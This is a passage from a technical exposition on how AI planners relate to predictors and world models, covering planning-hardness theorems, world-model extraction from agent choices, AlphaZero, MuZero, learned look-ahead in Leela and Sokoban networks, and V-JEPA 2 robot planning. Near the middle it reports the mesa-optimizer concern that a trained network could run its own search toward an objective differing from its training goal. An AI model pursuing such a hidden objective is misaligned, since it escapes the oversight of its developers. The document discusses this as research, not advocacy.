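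All these limits concern the number of calls to a simulator. They are theorems, so faster computers or better algorithms will not change them. But they apply only to a planner that cannot look inside the simulator. Anyone who could read the code for the branching tree would look up which end point gives the reward. A company that sells access to a predictor's answers but keeps the model secret therefore puts its customers under a limit that does not bind the company or anyone who steals the model.

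When a planner can inspect the simulator, the difficulty of planning depends on how long it takes to compute a good plan, and the known limits on that time rest on unproved assumptions. For example, 3-SAT is the problem of finding true-or-false values for a set of variables that satisfy a list of short conditions. It can easily be made into a planning problem in which each step sets one variable and the last step gives a reward if all the conditions hold. A planner that can only call this simulator may have to try every combination, but one that can read the conditions can run the best available 3-SAT algorithm.

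Researchers long relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that every algorithm for the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) used a version that also covers randomized algorithms. It describes learning problems in which a modest number of samples contains enough information to find a good policy, but finding one takes more than polynomial time if the hypothesis holds. Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2023), in *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, strengthened the lower bound to exponential in the number of features and the horizon. *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial $q^{\pi}$-Realizability* (2025) relies on the same hypothesis for a related problem.

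In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, notes that the result came with a computer-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic also published a refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), whose title describes a running time that grows more slowly than any exponential. An algorithm this fast also refutes the randomized version of the hypothesis, which rules out ordinary algorithms as well as those with random steps. The theorems that assume the hypothesis are still valid, but their assumption is false, so they no longer show that planning takes a long time. That does not make these planning problems easy. Kane and colleagues also report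 that the 2022 problems have no polynomial-time algorithm unless NP = RP, a weaker result that does not rely on the hypothesis and so still holds. NP = RP would mean that algorithms with random steps can quickly solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Ruling this out would also settle P versus NP, which is still open.

### Recovering a simulator from choices

Planning uses a world model and a goal to work out what to do. Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's goal from its behaviour and a world model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) supplied the remaining combination, deriving a world model from an agent's behaviour and goals. Its theorem counts against the roboticist Rodney Brooks's proposal that the world is its own best model and intelligent behaviour does not require an internal one.

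The theorem assumes a world with a finite number of situations, in which the agent can see its situation and can eventually get from any situation to any other, and the probabilities of each action's outcomes never change. The agent receives a goal, which can be a sequence of subgoals, and chooses actions. The goal's depth is the number of subgoals. An agent has failure rate δ if, for every goal up to some depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. The theorem does not require the agent to be rational in any other way, or to have been built or trained in a particular way.

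The method resembles offering someone a series of bets. Suppose an observer wants to find p, the probability that the delivery robot gets through a certain swing door when it pushes. The observer gives it a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- beep first, then push the door 50 times and get through *at most* k times, or
- flash a light first, then push the door 50 times and get through *more than* k times.

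The robot has to return to the door after each push, and it cannot change how often the door opens. It can only choose the more likely alternative, and its first action shows which one it chose. When k is 0, getting through more than k times is almost certain, so the robot flashes its light. As the observer raises k, the robot eventually beeps instead. If p is 0.5, the chance of getting through at most 24 times is 44 percent, and the chance of at most 25 is 56 percent. A perfect robot therefore switches at 25, and 25/50 gives the correct value of p.

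An imperfect robot may switch too early or too late. Theorem 1 limits the resulting error in the estimate P̂ of a probability P:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Fifty pushes make a goal of depth 101, with two subgoals for each push and one for the opening signal. For P = 0.5 and a robot that always does as well as possible, the expression under the root is 0.5/100, so the error is at most about 0.07. At a failure rate of one half, it is at most 0.10. Both limits are loose. At a failure rate of one half, for example, the robot may choose either alternative as long as it is at least half as likely as the other. Under the binomial distribution, the robot can then switch only between 23 and 27, so the estimate is within 0.04.

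Testing an agent on deeper goals can make up for its low competence. If an agent achieves only 1 percent of the best possible success rate, but maintains that rate on goals of depth 5,001, we can still estimate this probability from it to within 0.10. The estimate is less useful for rare events. If an accident has a probability of 0.001, the limit on the error at depth 101 is 0.0045, more than four times the probability. An agent can therefore be very good at goals of this depth with almost no information about how often the accident happens, although accidents may be what its operators care about most.

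Extraction also takes little work compared with planning. An observer who halves the range of possible switching points each time needs about six such goals to find one probability. But building a full simulator means repeating this for every combination of situation, action and next situation. Extraction therefore takes more work as the world gets larger, whereas sparse sampling takes more work as the plan gets longer.

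A dispatcher who handles only one kind of delivery can rate a route at a glance without a world model. But if the dispatcher could make near-optimal choices for any sequence of deliveries, including odd either-or requests, those choices would contain a model of the city, even if the dispatcher never consulted it. Richens and colleagues note that their proof requires competence at only a small set of goals. Training on a few simple tasks could therefore, in principle, give an agent enough information to plan for tasks it wasn't trained on.

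In 1970, the cyberneticians Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a famous theorem that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues point out that, under this theorem, even a regulator that always takes the same action counts as a model. Their own theorem is stronger because the recovered model predicts what the world will do.

### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the method on a randomly generated world with 20 situations and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount, and then estimated every transition probability from the agents' choices. With goals of depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for the least trained agents to 0.034 for the most trained. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but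 the method still worked well on average.

The agents in this experiment were model-based, meaning that each learned a table of transition probabilities and planned with it. The extraction method used only the agents' choices. The experiment therefore confirms that an observer can recover a model that an agent already has, but it does not test the more surprising part of the theorem, that an agent trained without a model must acquire one. The results also suggest that the extracted model is no more accurate than the one the agent learned. For the least trained agents, increasing the depth from 50 to 600 reduced the average error only from 0.157 to 0.155.

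### Agents that guess and agents that cannot see

The proof by Richens and colleagues covers only agents that never choose at random and can always see their situation. Cifuentes (2026) removed both restrictions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*.

For agents that choose at random, the result holds only if the failure rate is below one half. A robot that tossed a coin for every either-or goal would pick the better alternative half the time, which is enough for a failure rate of one half, but its choices would contain no information about the door. Below that rate, the observer can give the robot the same goal many times and see which signal it gives more often. The estimates are somewhat less accurate. For 50 pushes, a probability of 0.5 and no failures, the error is at most about 0.11 instead of 0.07, and at a failure rate of one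 quarter it is at most about 0.14.

Cifuentes also simplified the goals. In full, the bet on 50 pushes lists every possible series of successes and failures, about 10¹⁵ of them, and it is hard to imagine training an agent on such goals. The new proof uses goals with only two alternatives, such as getting through the door once or failing several times in a row. If p is 0.2, one success is less likely than seven failures in a row (0.21) but more likely than eight (0.17). An agent that makes both choices correctly shows that p lies between 0.188 and 0.204. This proof requires an agent that does not choose at random.

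The theorem still holds for agents with limited sight, even when every situation looks the same to the agent and it never knows where it is. This is possible because the goals have no time limit. A robot that wanders at random will eventually push the door 50 times, so the only decision that requires knowledge is the first one, when it chooses a side of the bet. It may achieve the goal without being able to tell that it has.

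As Cifuentes acknowledges, this depends on defining the goals by what really happens. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent that always saw the same thing could be optimal with no information about the world. A penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false. Real agents usually have deadlines and get feedback only on what they or their trainers can observe, so the extension applies less to them than its title suggests.

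### Agents that look one step ahead

Theorem 1 gives no useful limit for goals of depth 1, and Richens and colleagues proved a second theorem to find out why. It covers agents that are optimal for goals they must achieve with their next action. Such an agent has to pick the action most likely to succeed, but it doesn't need to know how likely that is. A robot that has to be one square east after its next move can choose "east" whether the move works 99 percent of the time or 5 percent, as long as no other move works better.

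The proof uses a world in which every action has the same effects, so every choice is optimal whatever the transition probabilities are. Any choices an observer records could have been made in such a world. They are therefore consistent with any value of any single transition probability, and no method of extraction could use them to narrow that value down.

This only partly fits the hope that short-sighted systems are safer. The theorem shows that an agent can be optimal one step ahead without containing a world model, but a particular agent may still contain one. A scaffold could also get a short-sighted agent to reach distant goals by giving it one target after another. To choose those targets well, the scaffold would need its own world model or a person to supply the plan.

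### What the two directions leave unproved

Someone could combine the theorems by extracting a simulator from the choices of an agent that accepts only approved goals, then attaching a new goal score and running sparse sampling on the result. Richens and colleagues suggest a better use, which is to extract a capable agent's world model so that people can check its plans for safety. Both uses would require a far more efficient extraction method, because any realistic world has too many transitions to list.

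A planner that is good at enough different goals contains a predictor, whatever its design, but turning a predictor into a planner takes repeated calls to the predictor. The theorems put the number of calls anywhere from a few hundred to more than anyone could ever make, depending on how far ahead the plan must look, how many new situations the actions lead to, and how good the source of candidates is. No theorem gives these quantities for writing software or running a company, so people have to measure the number of calls on working systems.

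Sparse sampling also assumes that the simulator is correct, but a learned simulator contains errors like the missing glass partition, and a search can encounter them. Theorem 1 shows only that the information is present in the agent's choices. The agent may never use it to plan, and Richens and colleagues don't claim that it does.

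## AlphaZero and MuZero: game programs with and without search

Board games are a good place to test whether evaluating an action requires the world model that search uses. The rules of chess or Go are a perfect world model, because they determine what the board looks like after any move. Game programs also keep their rules, neural networks and search code separate, so researchers can remove the search and measure how much weaker the program becomes when the networks play alone.

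### How AlphaZero chooses a move

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. As Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) describe it in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, it has all four parts of a planner. The world model is the exact rules of the game. The source of candidates is a neural network that takes a position and gives each move a probability. The goal score is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The search can't follow every line of play to the end, so the network also estimates this score from any position where the search stops.

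The search method, Monte Carlo tree search, explores one line of play at a time:

1. Starting from the present position, follow the most promising moves until they lead to a position the search has not examined.
2. Run the network on that position to get its estimated result and its move probabilities.
3. Include the estimate in the average value of every move along the line.
4. Repeat, typically several hundred times, then play the move that the search tried most often.

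A move is promising if it has a high average value or if the search has rarely tried it. The program adds a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N) to the move's average value, where P is the network's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has tried it. Suppose one move has a probability of 90 percent and 95 tries, and another has 10 percent and 5 tries. The second move's bonus is about 1.8 times the first's (0.1/6 against 0.9/96), so the search may try the second move next even if its average value is slightly lower.

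Sparse sampling tries every action equally often, whereas AlphaZero concentrates its search on a few. AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second, against 70 million for Stockfish, the leading conventional program of the time. In a 100-game match between the two, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none.

The network also learns from the search. After each game of self-play, training moves the network's probabilities closer to the share of tries the search gave each move, and its estimates closer to the final result. So the network learns to predict what a search would choose, and a better network makes the next search stronger.

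### How strong the networks are alone

The clearest early measurement of what search adds comes from AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, rated it on the Elo scale, on which a player 200 points ahead wins about 75 percent of games. The program reached 5,185 with five seconds of search per move, and 3,055 when it played the network's most probable move without searching. By the Elo formula, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. But the network alone was only 89 points below the version of AlphaGo that used search to beat the European Go champion in 2015, so a network can play Go very well without explicitly looking ahead.

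*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) reports a chess tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero. The ratings below come from that tournament and have margins of error of 16 to 25 points. They are not comparable with the Go ratings.

| Program | Network picks the move | Network rates the position after each move | Search with 400 simulations |
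|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

Only the first column shows play without a world model. To use a network that rates positions, a program must first work out the position after each legal move, about 30 on average. This is a search one step deep. It adds 215 points to AlphaZero and 126 to Leela, although part of the gain may come from the network's two outputs learning from different targets. Full search adds more than 400 points to each program.

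The strongest chess programs still search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives their April 2026 ratings as 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela, on yet another scale. Stockfish now uses a neural network to evaluate positions, but its search method is largely unchanged.

### Rating a move without simulating it

A program can also rate a move directly, without working out the position that follows. Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind built such a program to find out how much of the skill of a chess engine that uses search they could put into a neural network. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position, taking a twentieth of a second for each. The resulting 15.3 billion ratings would have taken one copy of Stockfish about 24 years.

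They then trained a transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, to predict these ratings. Its input is a position and a move, and its output is a probability for each of 128 ranges of winning chances, from which the program calculates an average. The largest version has 270 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. One line of code turns it into a chess player:

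```
best_move = max(legal_moves(board), key=lambda move: rate(board, move))
```

The `rate` function is the network. The program never computes the board that a move would produce, yet it reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4 percent of 10,000 puzzles, about as many as AlphaZero solved with search. Memorization can't explain this, since only 1.33 percent of the puzzle positions were in the training data.

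Against other programs on Lichess, the network's rating was only 2,299, lower than its rating against people. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three reasons: people resign lost games, while programs play on; people and programs rarely play each other, so ratings may not be comparable between the two groups; and programs punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. Stockfish, at the setting that produced the training data, scored 2,713 against programs, so the network learned much, but not all, of what Stockfish could do.

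One weakness of the network is that it rates every winning move at nearly 100 percent, whether the move forces checkmate in three moves or in five, so it may switch from one winning plan to another without ever finishing the game. To prevent this, the program runs Stockfish when its five best moves all have ratings above 99 percent. If Stockfish also rates them as winning, the program plays the one Stockfish ranks highest. The "searchless" player therefore had some help from a search engine during its games.

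Leela's developers soon surpassed this result. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) presents a design specialized for chess. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that versions of it similar in size to their own network play better with less computation.

These networks are a counterexample to the claim that evaluation needs a world model at the time of use. They are weaker evidence that a world model is unnecessary altogether, because Stockfish used the exact rules and a search to produce every training label. The ratings also serve only one goal. To pursue a different goal, such as losing as quickly as possible or winning without moving the queen, a program that searches using the rules would need only a new goal score, while the network would need billions of new labels.

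Rating actions directly also doesn't make a system safer. A network that does this already includes the goal, so a programmer only has to add a list of actions and code that picks the highest-rated one.

### MuZero's world model

Chess programmers can write down the rules, but nobody can do this for an office or a hospital. MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, learns its own world model. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built it from three functions:

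- h turns what the program observes, such as a screen image, into a list of numbers called a hidden state.
- g takes a hidden state and an action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state.
- f takes a hidden state and predicts a probability for each action and the total future reward.

The search is similar to AlphaZero's, with g in place of the rules. To train the functions, the program takes a stretch of a game it has played and feeds the actions it took into g for five steps. It then adjusts all three functions together so that the predicted rewards, action probabilities and future totals match the rewards it received, the choices its search made and the results that followed. The training never compares a hidden state with the actual board or screen, so the model has to predict only what the search will use.

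This was enough for MuZero to match AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceed it at Go, without being given the rules. On 57 Atari video games, MuZero's median score was about 20 times that of human testers. An earlier program, R2D2, came close to that median by learning to rate actions from experience, without a world model or a search program to learn from. This strengthens the counterexample from chess. But when Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a version of MuZero to rate actions directly in Ms. Pacman, without search, it learned much more slowly and ended with a much lower score. A world model can therefore be very useful in training even if the finished program would not need it.

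A model like this makes a poor oracle, because most questions about the future are not about rewards. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju and colleagues, 2024) describes MuZero programs trained together with a decoder, an extra network that turns hidden states back into pictures. In Go, the decoder drew the stones accurately, at least for a few steps ahead. In Breakout, where the player hits a ball with a paddle, it could not recover the ball even from the hidden state for the current screen, although the program played well. The hidden state may still contain the ball's position, since a decoder loses little accuracy by leaving out something so small.

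MuZero's searches also included impossible futures. In Gomoku, where the first player to line up five stones wins, the search placed stones on occupied points and continued after one side had won. Its prediction of the winner usually stayed correct for about ten moves past the end of the game, so the errors did little harm to its play. But a person who used the same model to predict the board would get nonsensical predictions.

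*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) reports that a version of MuZero that also learned to predict its observations had a slightly more accurate model but behaved much like the standard version.

### Evaluating someone else's plan

Rewards are the one subject on which MuZero's model should be a good oracle. A user could feed any sequence of actions into g and add up the predicted rewards, as `evaluate` did for the delivery robot. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 80 trained programs on three games: Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a cart), Lunar Lander and Breakout.

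Researchers first had MuZero's learned model evaluate MuZero's own way of playing. The model's predictions were almost perfect one or two steps ahead and became steadily worse further ahead. They then tested the model on every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four actions in the other games. The less likely MuZero was to choose a sequence, the larger the error in the model's predicted reward. A model from early in training was also bad at evaluating the better play that the same program learned later, except in Breakout, where the test may have been too short to show a difference.

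This limits what search can find. Jinke He and colleagues replaced the network's move probabilities with equal ones, so that the search favored no action in advance, and estimated future rewards by playing random actions in the model. This search worked with the true rules, but with MuZero's model it worked only partly in Cart Pole and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. When they restored the learned probabilities, search improved on the network's own choices in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though much less than with the true rules.

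The learned probabilities therefore save time, as in AlphaZero, and also keep the search among actions for which the model is accurate. In the delivery example, a robot that considered only routes it had already travelled would never have planned a path through the glass partition.

These were small games, and MuZero's model does better in some other games. In Go, Schrittwieser and colleagues found that searches of up to ten seconds worked as well with the model as with the exact rules, although the model had been trained with searches of about a tenth of a second. But those searches still used the learned move probabilities, so they do not show that the model could evaluate a plan proposed by someone else.

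So evaluation and search can share a world model that is reliable only for the planner's own kind of plan. People therefore could not safely take the model out of a successful planner and use it to check proposals from elsewhere. This limited reliability is consistent with the theorem by Richens and colleagues that a world model can be recovered from a general agent's choices, because their agents are competent at many goals and each MuZero is trained for only one.

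### Look-ahead without search code

A program may still search after its search code is removed. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) warned that training, which is itself a search for good parameters, could produce a network that runs its own search. The paper calls the training process the base optimizer and such a network a mesa-optimizer. It adds that the base optimizer's safety properties may not carry over to the mesa-optimizer, whose objective might be different. This concern was mostly theoretical at the time.

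Some of the first evidence of learned look-ahead in a strong game-playing network came from the chess program Leela. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network that proposes Leela's moves, with the search switched off. They selected 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not. In each puzzle, the player makes a move, the opponent replies, and the player makes a second move that the first one prepared.

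The network keeps separate internal numbers for each of the 64 squares. The researchers ran it on a puzzle and on a slightly altered board, then copied the numbers for one square from the altered run into the original. Copying the numbers for the square where the player's second move would land was enough, on average, to reduce a 50 percent probability for the correct first move to 13 percent. The most influential of the unrelated squares would typically have reduced it only to 37 percent. The researchers could also read the second move from the network's internal numbers with 92 percent accuracy.

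This shows look-ahead along one line of play, in positions chosen because they were likely to require it. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares several lines, as a search would. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) presents evidence that the network considers alternative lines and that it processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead, counting both players' moves.

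The look-ahead does not always decide the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found 8,648 puzzles in which the network had the correct move at an intermediate stage but output a different one. The look-ahead worked normally in these puzzles, but the last layers were biased toward safer moves, often over a winning sacrifice. When the researchers weakened this bias, the network solved 71.7 percent of the puzzles. Finding a search inside a network therefore does not show that the search controls the output, and a wrong answer does not prove that the network failed to find the right one.

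The evidence for a complete internal planner is stronger in Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push may make the puzzle unsolvable. Researchers trained agents to play it by reinforcement learning, with no search code and no separate world model. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) say that such an agent must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them to count as a planner. They could read from the agent's internal activations which way it would later push a box from each square. They saw the agent start with an obvious route, drop that route as impossible, and form a longer one. They could also make the agent follow a different plan by changing these activations.

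Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the method from the weights of a similar network. The network extends paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Some weights encode how each push changes a box's position, which is part of a world model. Obstacles produce negative values that spread back along a path and erase its last steps, so that another path can replace it. When paths conflict, the one with the strongest signal suppresses the others. The network has at least a rough version of all four parts of a planner.

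Disrupting the network's memory of these paths reduced the proportion of puzzles it solved by 57.6 percent, while disrupting the rest of its memory reduced it by 10.5 percent. The researchers also understood the method well enough to get a network trained on 10-by-10 boards to solve a 40-by-40 one, by strengthening the weights that lengthen paths.

This confirms the first part of the 2019 warning, that training can produce a network that searches. It is not evidence for the more worrying part, that such a network could pursue a different objective from the one it was trained on, because this network plans how to put boxes on targets, which is what it was trained to do.

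### Whether prediction training is enough

The Sokoban agents learned from rewards, so they do not show what happens to a system that learns only to predict. Leela's network is more relevant because, according to Jenner and colleagues, the version they studied was trained by supervised learning to reproduce the results of an earlier version's searches. Training on prediction alone has therefore produced look-ahead in at least one strong network.

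But that network predicted a planner's choices, and looking ahead is a good way to predict those. The result may not apply to a system like GraphCast, whose weather data contain no decisions. Language models are somewhere in between, since people often plan what they write. Jenner and colleagues mention earlier work that partly recovered a language model's upcoming words from its internal numbers, but that work did not focus on whether this information influenced the model's next word.

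Internal look-ahead also complicates the direct-rating counterexample. The transformer built by Ruoss and colleagues is similar to Leela's network in design and strength, and Jenner and colleagues suggest that it too may have learned to look ahead. If so, the network rates some moves by simulating their consequences, even though its code contains no search.

Controlling the code around a predictor may therefore not be enough to keep it from becoming a planner. A reviewer can find a loop like `best_plan` by reading the scaffold, but researchers took several years to find the one in the Sokoban network. The proposal for a "Scientist AI" addresses the further question of whether a predictor that searches internally could also acquire a goal of its own.

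## V-JEPA 2: a video predictor turned into a robot planner

MuZero learned its world model from its own games, so every position in its training data came with the move that led to it. Most recordings of the physical world don't include a record of the actions taken. A cooking video, for example, shows a hand and a pan but doesn't list the movements the cook chose. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues at Meta (2025) describe how they trained a system of that name on internet video and what they had to add to make it part of a planner for a robot arm.

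### Predicting missing video

JEPA stands for joint-embedding predictive architecture, a design with two neural networks, an encoder and a predictor. The encoder turns patches of video into lists of numbers, called a representation. The training program hides some of the patches, and the predictor predicts their representation from the remaining patches. The encoder could make this task trivial by producing the same numbers for every video, so the program takes the correct answers from a slowly updated copy of the encoder. Since the system predicts representations instead of pixels, it can ignore details such as the exact position of each leaf on a tree.

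Meta's researchers trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video and a million images, with no goals, rewards or actions. The largest encoder has a billion parameters. They also trained a small network on top of V-JEPA 2 to predict what a cook would do one second later. Its top five predictions included the right action about 40 percent of the time, compared with the previous record of 28 percent.

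This is a forecast of what people usually do. Assran and colleagues note that the predictions do not "directly take into account the causal effect of actions," so at this stage a robot could not use V-JEPA 2 to compare its own options, as planning requires.

### Adding the action

The researchers froze the encoder so that it would not change further, and trained a new predictor with 300 million parameters. They trained the predictor on less than 62 hours of data from Droid, a public collection of recordings in which people operate a robot arm by remote control. That is less than 1/16,000 of the amount of video used in the first stage.

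Each frame in these recordings comes with seven numbers: three for the position of the robot's hand, three for its orientation and one for its gripper. The researchers defined an action as the change in these numbers over a quarter of a second. The new predictor learns to predict the representation of the next frame from the frames, arm positions and actions so far. It also learns to predict two steps ahead from its own output, which reduces the build-up of errors. The training used no information about which task the operator was doing or whether the attempt succeeded. The finished model, V-JEPA 2-AC, therefore predicts the results of actions but has no goal.

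The original predictor had no input for an action, so wrapping code around it would not have been enough to make it a robot planner. This gives some support to the claim that a system can be limited to prediction. But overcoming this limit took only a few days' worth of public recordings and a model less than a third the size of the encoder.

### The planning loop

The rest of the planner is ordinary code. A person supplies a goal image, which is a photograph of the scene as it should look at the end. The encoder turns the goal image and the current camera image into representations of about 360,000 numbers each. The program then looks for the actions that minimize this quantity, which Assran and colleagues call an energy:

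E(a₁, …, a_T) = ‖P(a₁, …, a_T; s, z) − z_g‖₁

Here z is the representation of the current image, s is the position of the arm, and z_g is the representation of the goal image. P is the predictor's output after T actions. The bars with the small 1 mean the program subtracts z_g from P number by number, ignores the minus signs and adds up the differences. A low energy means the predicted scene resembles the goal image, so the goal score is the energy with its sign reversed.

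A robot's movements can vary continuously, so the program cannot list every action, as `best_plan` did for the delivery robot. It uses the cross-entropy method, which improves a set of random guesses over several rounds:

1. Give each number in the action a bell curve, centred on zero at first.
2. Draw 800 random actions from these curves.
3. Predict the result of each action and calculate its energy.
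4. Keep the actions with the lowest energy.
5. Move the centre of each curve to the average of the actions kept, and set its width to their spread.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until there have been ten rounds, then return the centres of the curves as the chosen action.

In code:

```
def choose_action(image, arm, goal_image):
    now, goal = encode(image), encode(goal_image)
    centre, width = 0, 1
    for i in range(10):
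        actions = sample(centre, width, 800)
        actions.sort(key=lambda a: distance(predict(now, arm, a), goal))
        best = actions[:KEEP]
        centre, width = average(best), spread(best)
    return centre
```

Suppose the gripper can move only left or right, and the goal is 5 cm to the right. The first round tries moves of −6, −2, 1, 4 and 8 cm, which would leave the gripper 11, 7, 4, 1 and 3 cm from the goal. The best two are 4 and 8, so the next curve is centred at 6 with a width of 2. The second round tries 3, 5, 6, 7 and 9. The best two are 5 and 6, so the next curve is centred at 5.5 with a width of 0.5.

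The method needs far fewer predictions than an exhaustive search, but it does not guarantee the best action. It returns an average of good actions, which it may never have evaluated. If some good actions pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, their average could lead straight into it, although later rounds usually settle on one side.

The robot carries out the first action, takes a new picture and plans again. In the experiments, it planned only one action ahead. Choosing each action took 8,000 predictions and 16 seconds on one graphics card.

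### Success rates

The researchers tested the planner on robot arms in two laboratories that do not appear in the training data, running each task ten times in each laboratory. They compared it with two other systems. Octo is a policy that imitates recorded behaviour and chooses actions without search. Its developers trained it on recordings from Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of more than a million, and Meta's team then trained it further on all of Droid. The other system was an early version of NVIDIA's Cosmos, a video generator that the team adapted to take actions as input and used in the same kind of planning loop. They tested Cosmos only in the second laboratory.

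| Task | Octo, both labs | V-JEPA 2-AC, both labs | Cosmos, second lab | V-JEPA 2-AC, second lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% | 0% | 60% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% | 20% | 20% |
| Move a cup already in the gripper | 15% | 75% | not tested | 60% |
| Move a box already in the gripper | 70% | 75% | not tested | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% | 0% | 80% |
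| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% | 0% | 50% |

The success percentages are imprecise because there were so few trials. Eight successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate of about 44 to 97 percent. The large gaps between V-JEPA 2-AC and Octo are still unlikely to be due to chance. Pick-and-place succeeded more often than grasping alone, even though it includes a grasp, so the results probably depend a lot on how the researchers set up and scored each task.

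Cosmos needed four minutes to choose one action, even with 80 samples per round instead of 800. At that speed, a full pick-and-place attempt takes more than an hour. Cosmos's weaker results could come from poorer predictions, fewer samples, or both. The comparison still shows that a model that produces realistic video can be of little use for planning. The review *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) cites an analysis that attributes the success of JEPA planners to combining action inputs with predicting representations instead of pixels.

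### What people still supplied

A planner that looks only one action ahead moves towards whatever looks more like the goal image. This is enough for reaching, but not for picking up a cup and putting it somewhere else, because the arm must first move away from where it should end up. For these tasks, people supplied two intermediate goal images, one showing the object in the gripper and the next showing it near its destination. The program worked towards the first image for 4 steps, the second for 10 and the final goal image for 4. In effect, people made the long-range plan and the program worked out the movements between its stages.

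The researchers also chose the camera's position by hand, trying several until they found one that worked. The predictor has to infer from the image which way the arm will move when commanded to go forward, which is hard when the robot's base is out of view. They limited each movement to about 13 cm because larger ones were rare in the training data. Such limits help keep a search away from plans that look good only because the model wrongly predicts their results.

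Even with this help, the model got some distances wrong. In one test, the correct movement was 10 cm, but the action with the lowest energy went only about half as far, though in the right direction. Replanning after each movement can correct such errors.

### Longer plans in 2026

Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues (2026) improved the encoder in *V-JEPA 2.1* and trained a predictor of the same design on it. The new encoder learns from visible patches as well as hidden ones, so it represents depth and fine detail better. When the robot planned one action ahead, its success at grasping a cup rose from 60 to 70 percent. Planning eight actions ahead raised it to 80 percent, whereas the original V-JEPA 2 did worse with longer plans. These are differences of one success in ten trials, so they are weak evidence on their own.

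A larger project did not need the intermediate images. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, trained predictors with up to 8 billion parameters on 6,692 hours of recordings with actions, from 12 types of robot. The planner receives one image of the finished task and looks five actions ahead. Each plan after the first takes ten rounds of 4,096 candidate plans, or about 200,000 one-step predictions for every two actions the robot takes. In 30 attempts at each task, the largest model succeeded 67 percent of the time at grasping, 50 percent at lifting an object and holding it up, and 27 percent at pick-and-place.

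The last figure is well below V-JEPA 2-AC's 65 to 80 percent. The tasks and scoring differed, but the drop suggests that the intermediate images had contributed a lot. People also still had to make the goal image by doing the task once beforehand, running the arm through a fixed motion and placing the object by hand.

In their work on RoboJEPA, Zholus and colleagues also found that a model's prediction error was a good guide to its success as a planner, and that both improved predictably with the amount of computation used in training. The models weren't trained to plan, but they got better at it because their predictions improved. In simulated kitchens, they first learned to move the arm, then to move while holding an object, then to get around obstacles, and finally to push objects.

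The one exception was that models trained to predict only two steps ahead did not reliably get better at going around obstacles as they grew, and a model with 300 million parameters could do better than one with a billion. When the researchers trained them to predict ten steps ahead, the larger models did better. Low error on short predictions is therefore not enough to make good long plans.

Zholus and colleagues describe their model as goal-agnostic and point out that the same model can evaluate any policy or plan for new goals. This is close to saying directly that evaluation and planning share a world model. They also released the models with the code for running them on robots, so nobody who downloads RoboJEPA has to write the planning loop.

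### Acting without a search

Other developers use the same encoder in robots that do not search. *V-JEPA Policy* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines V-JEPA 2.1's encoder with a predictor and a network that generates actions. The predictor takes a written instruction and forecasts how the scene will change as a robot carries it out. The action network uses the predictor's internal numbers to produce a series of movements without comparing alternatives.

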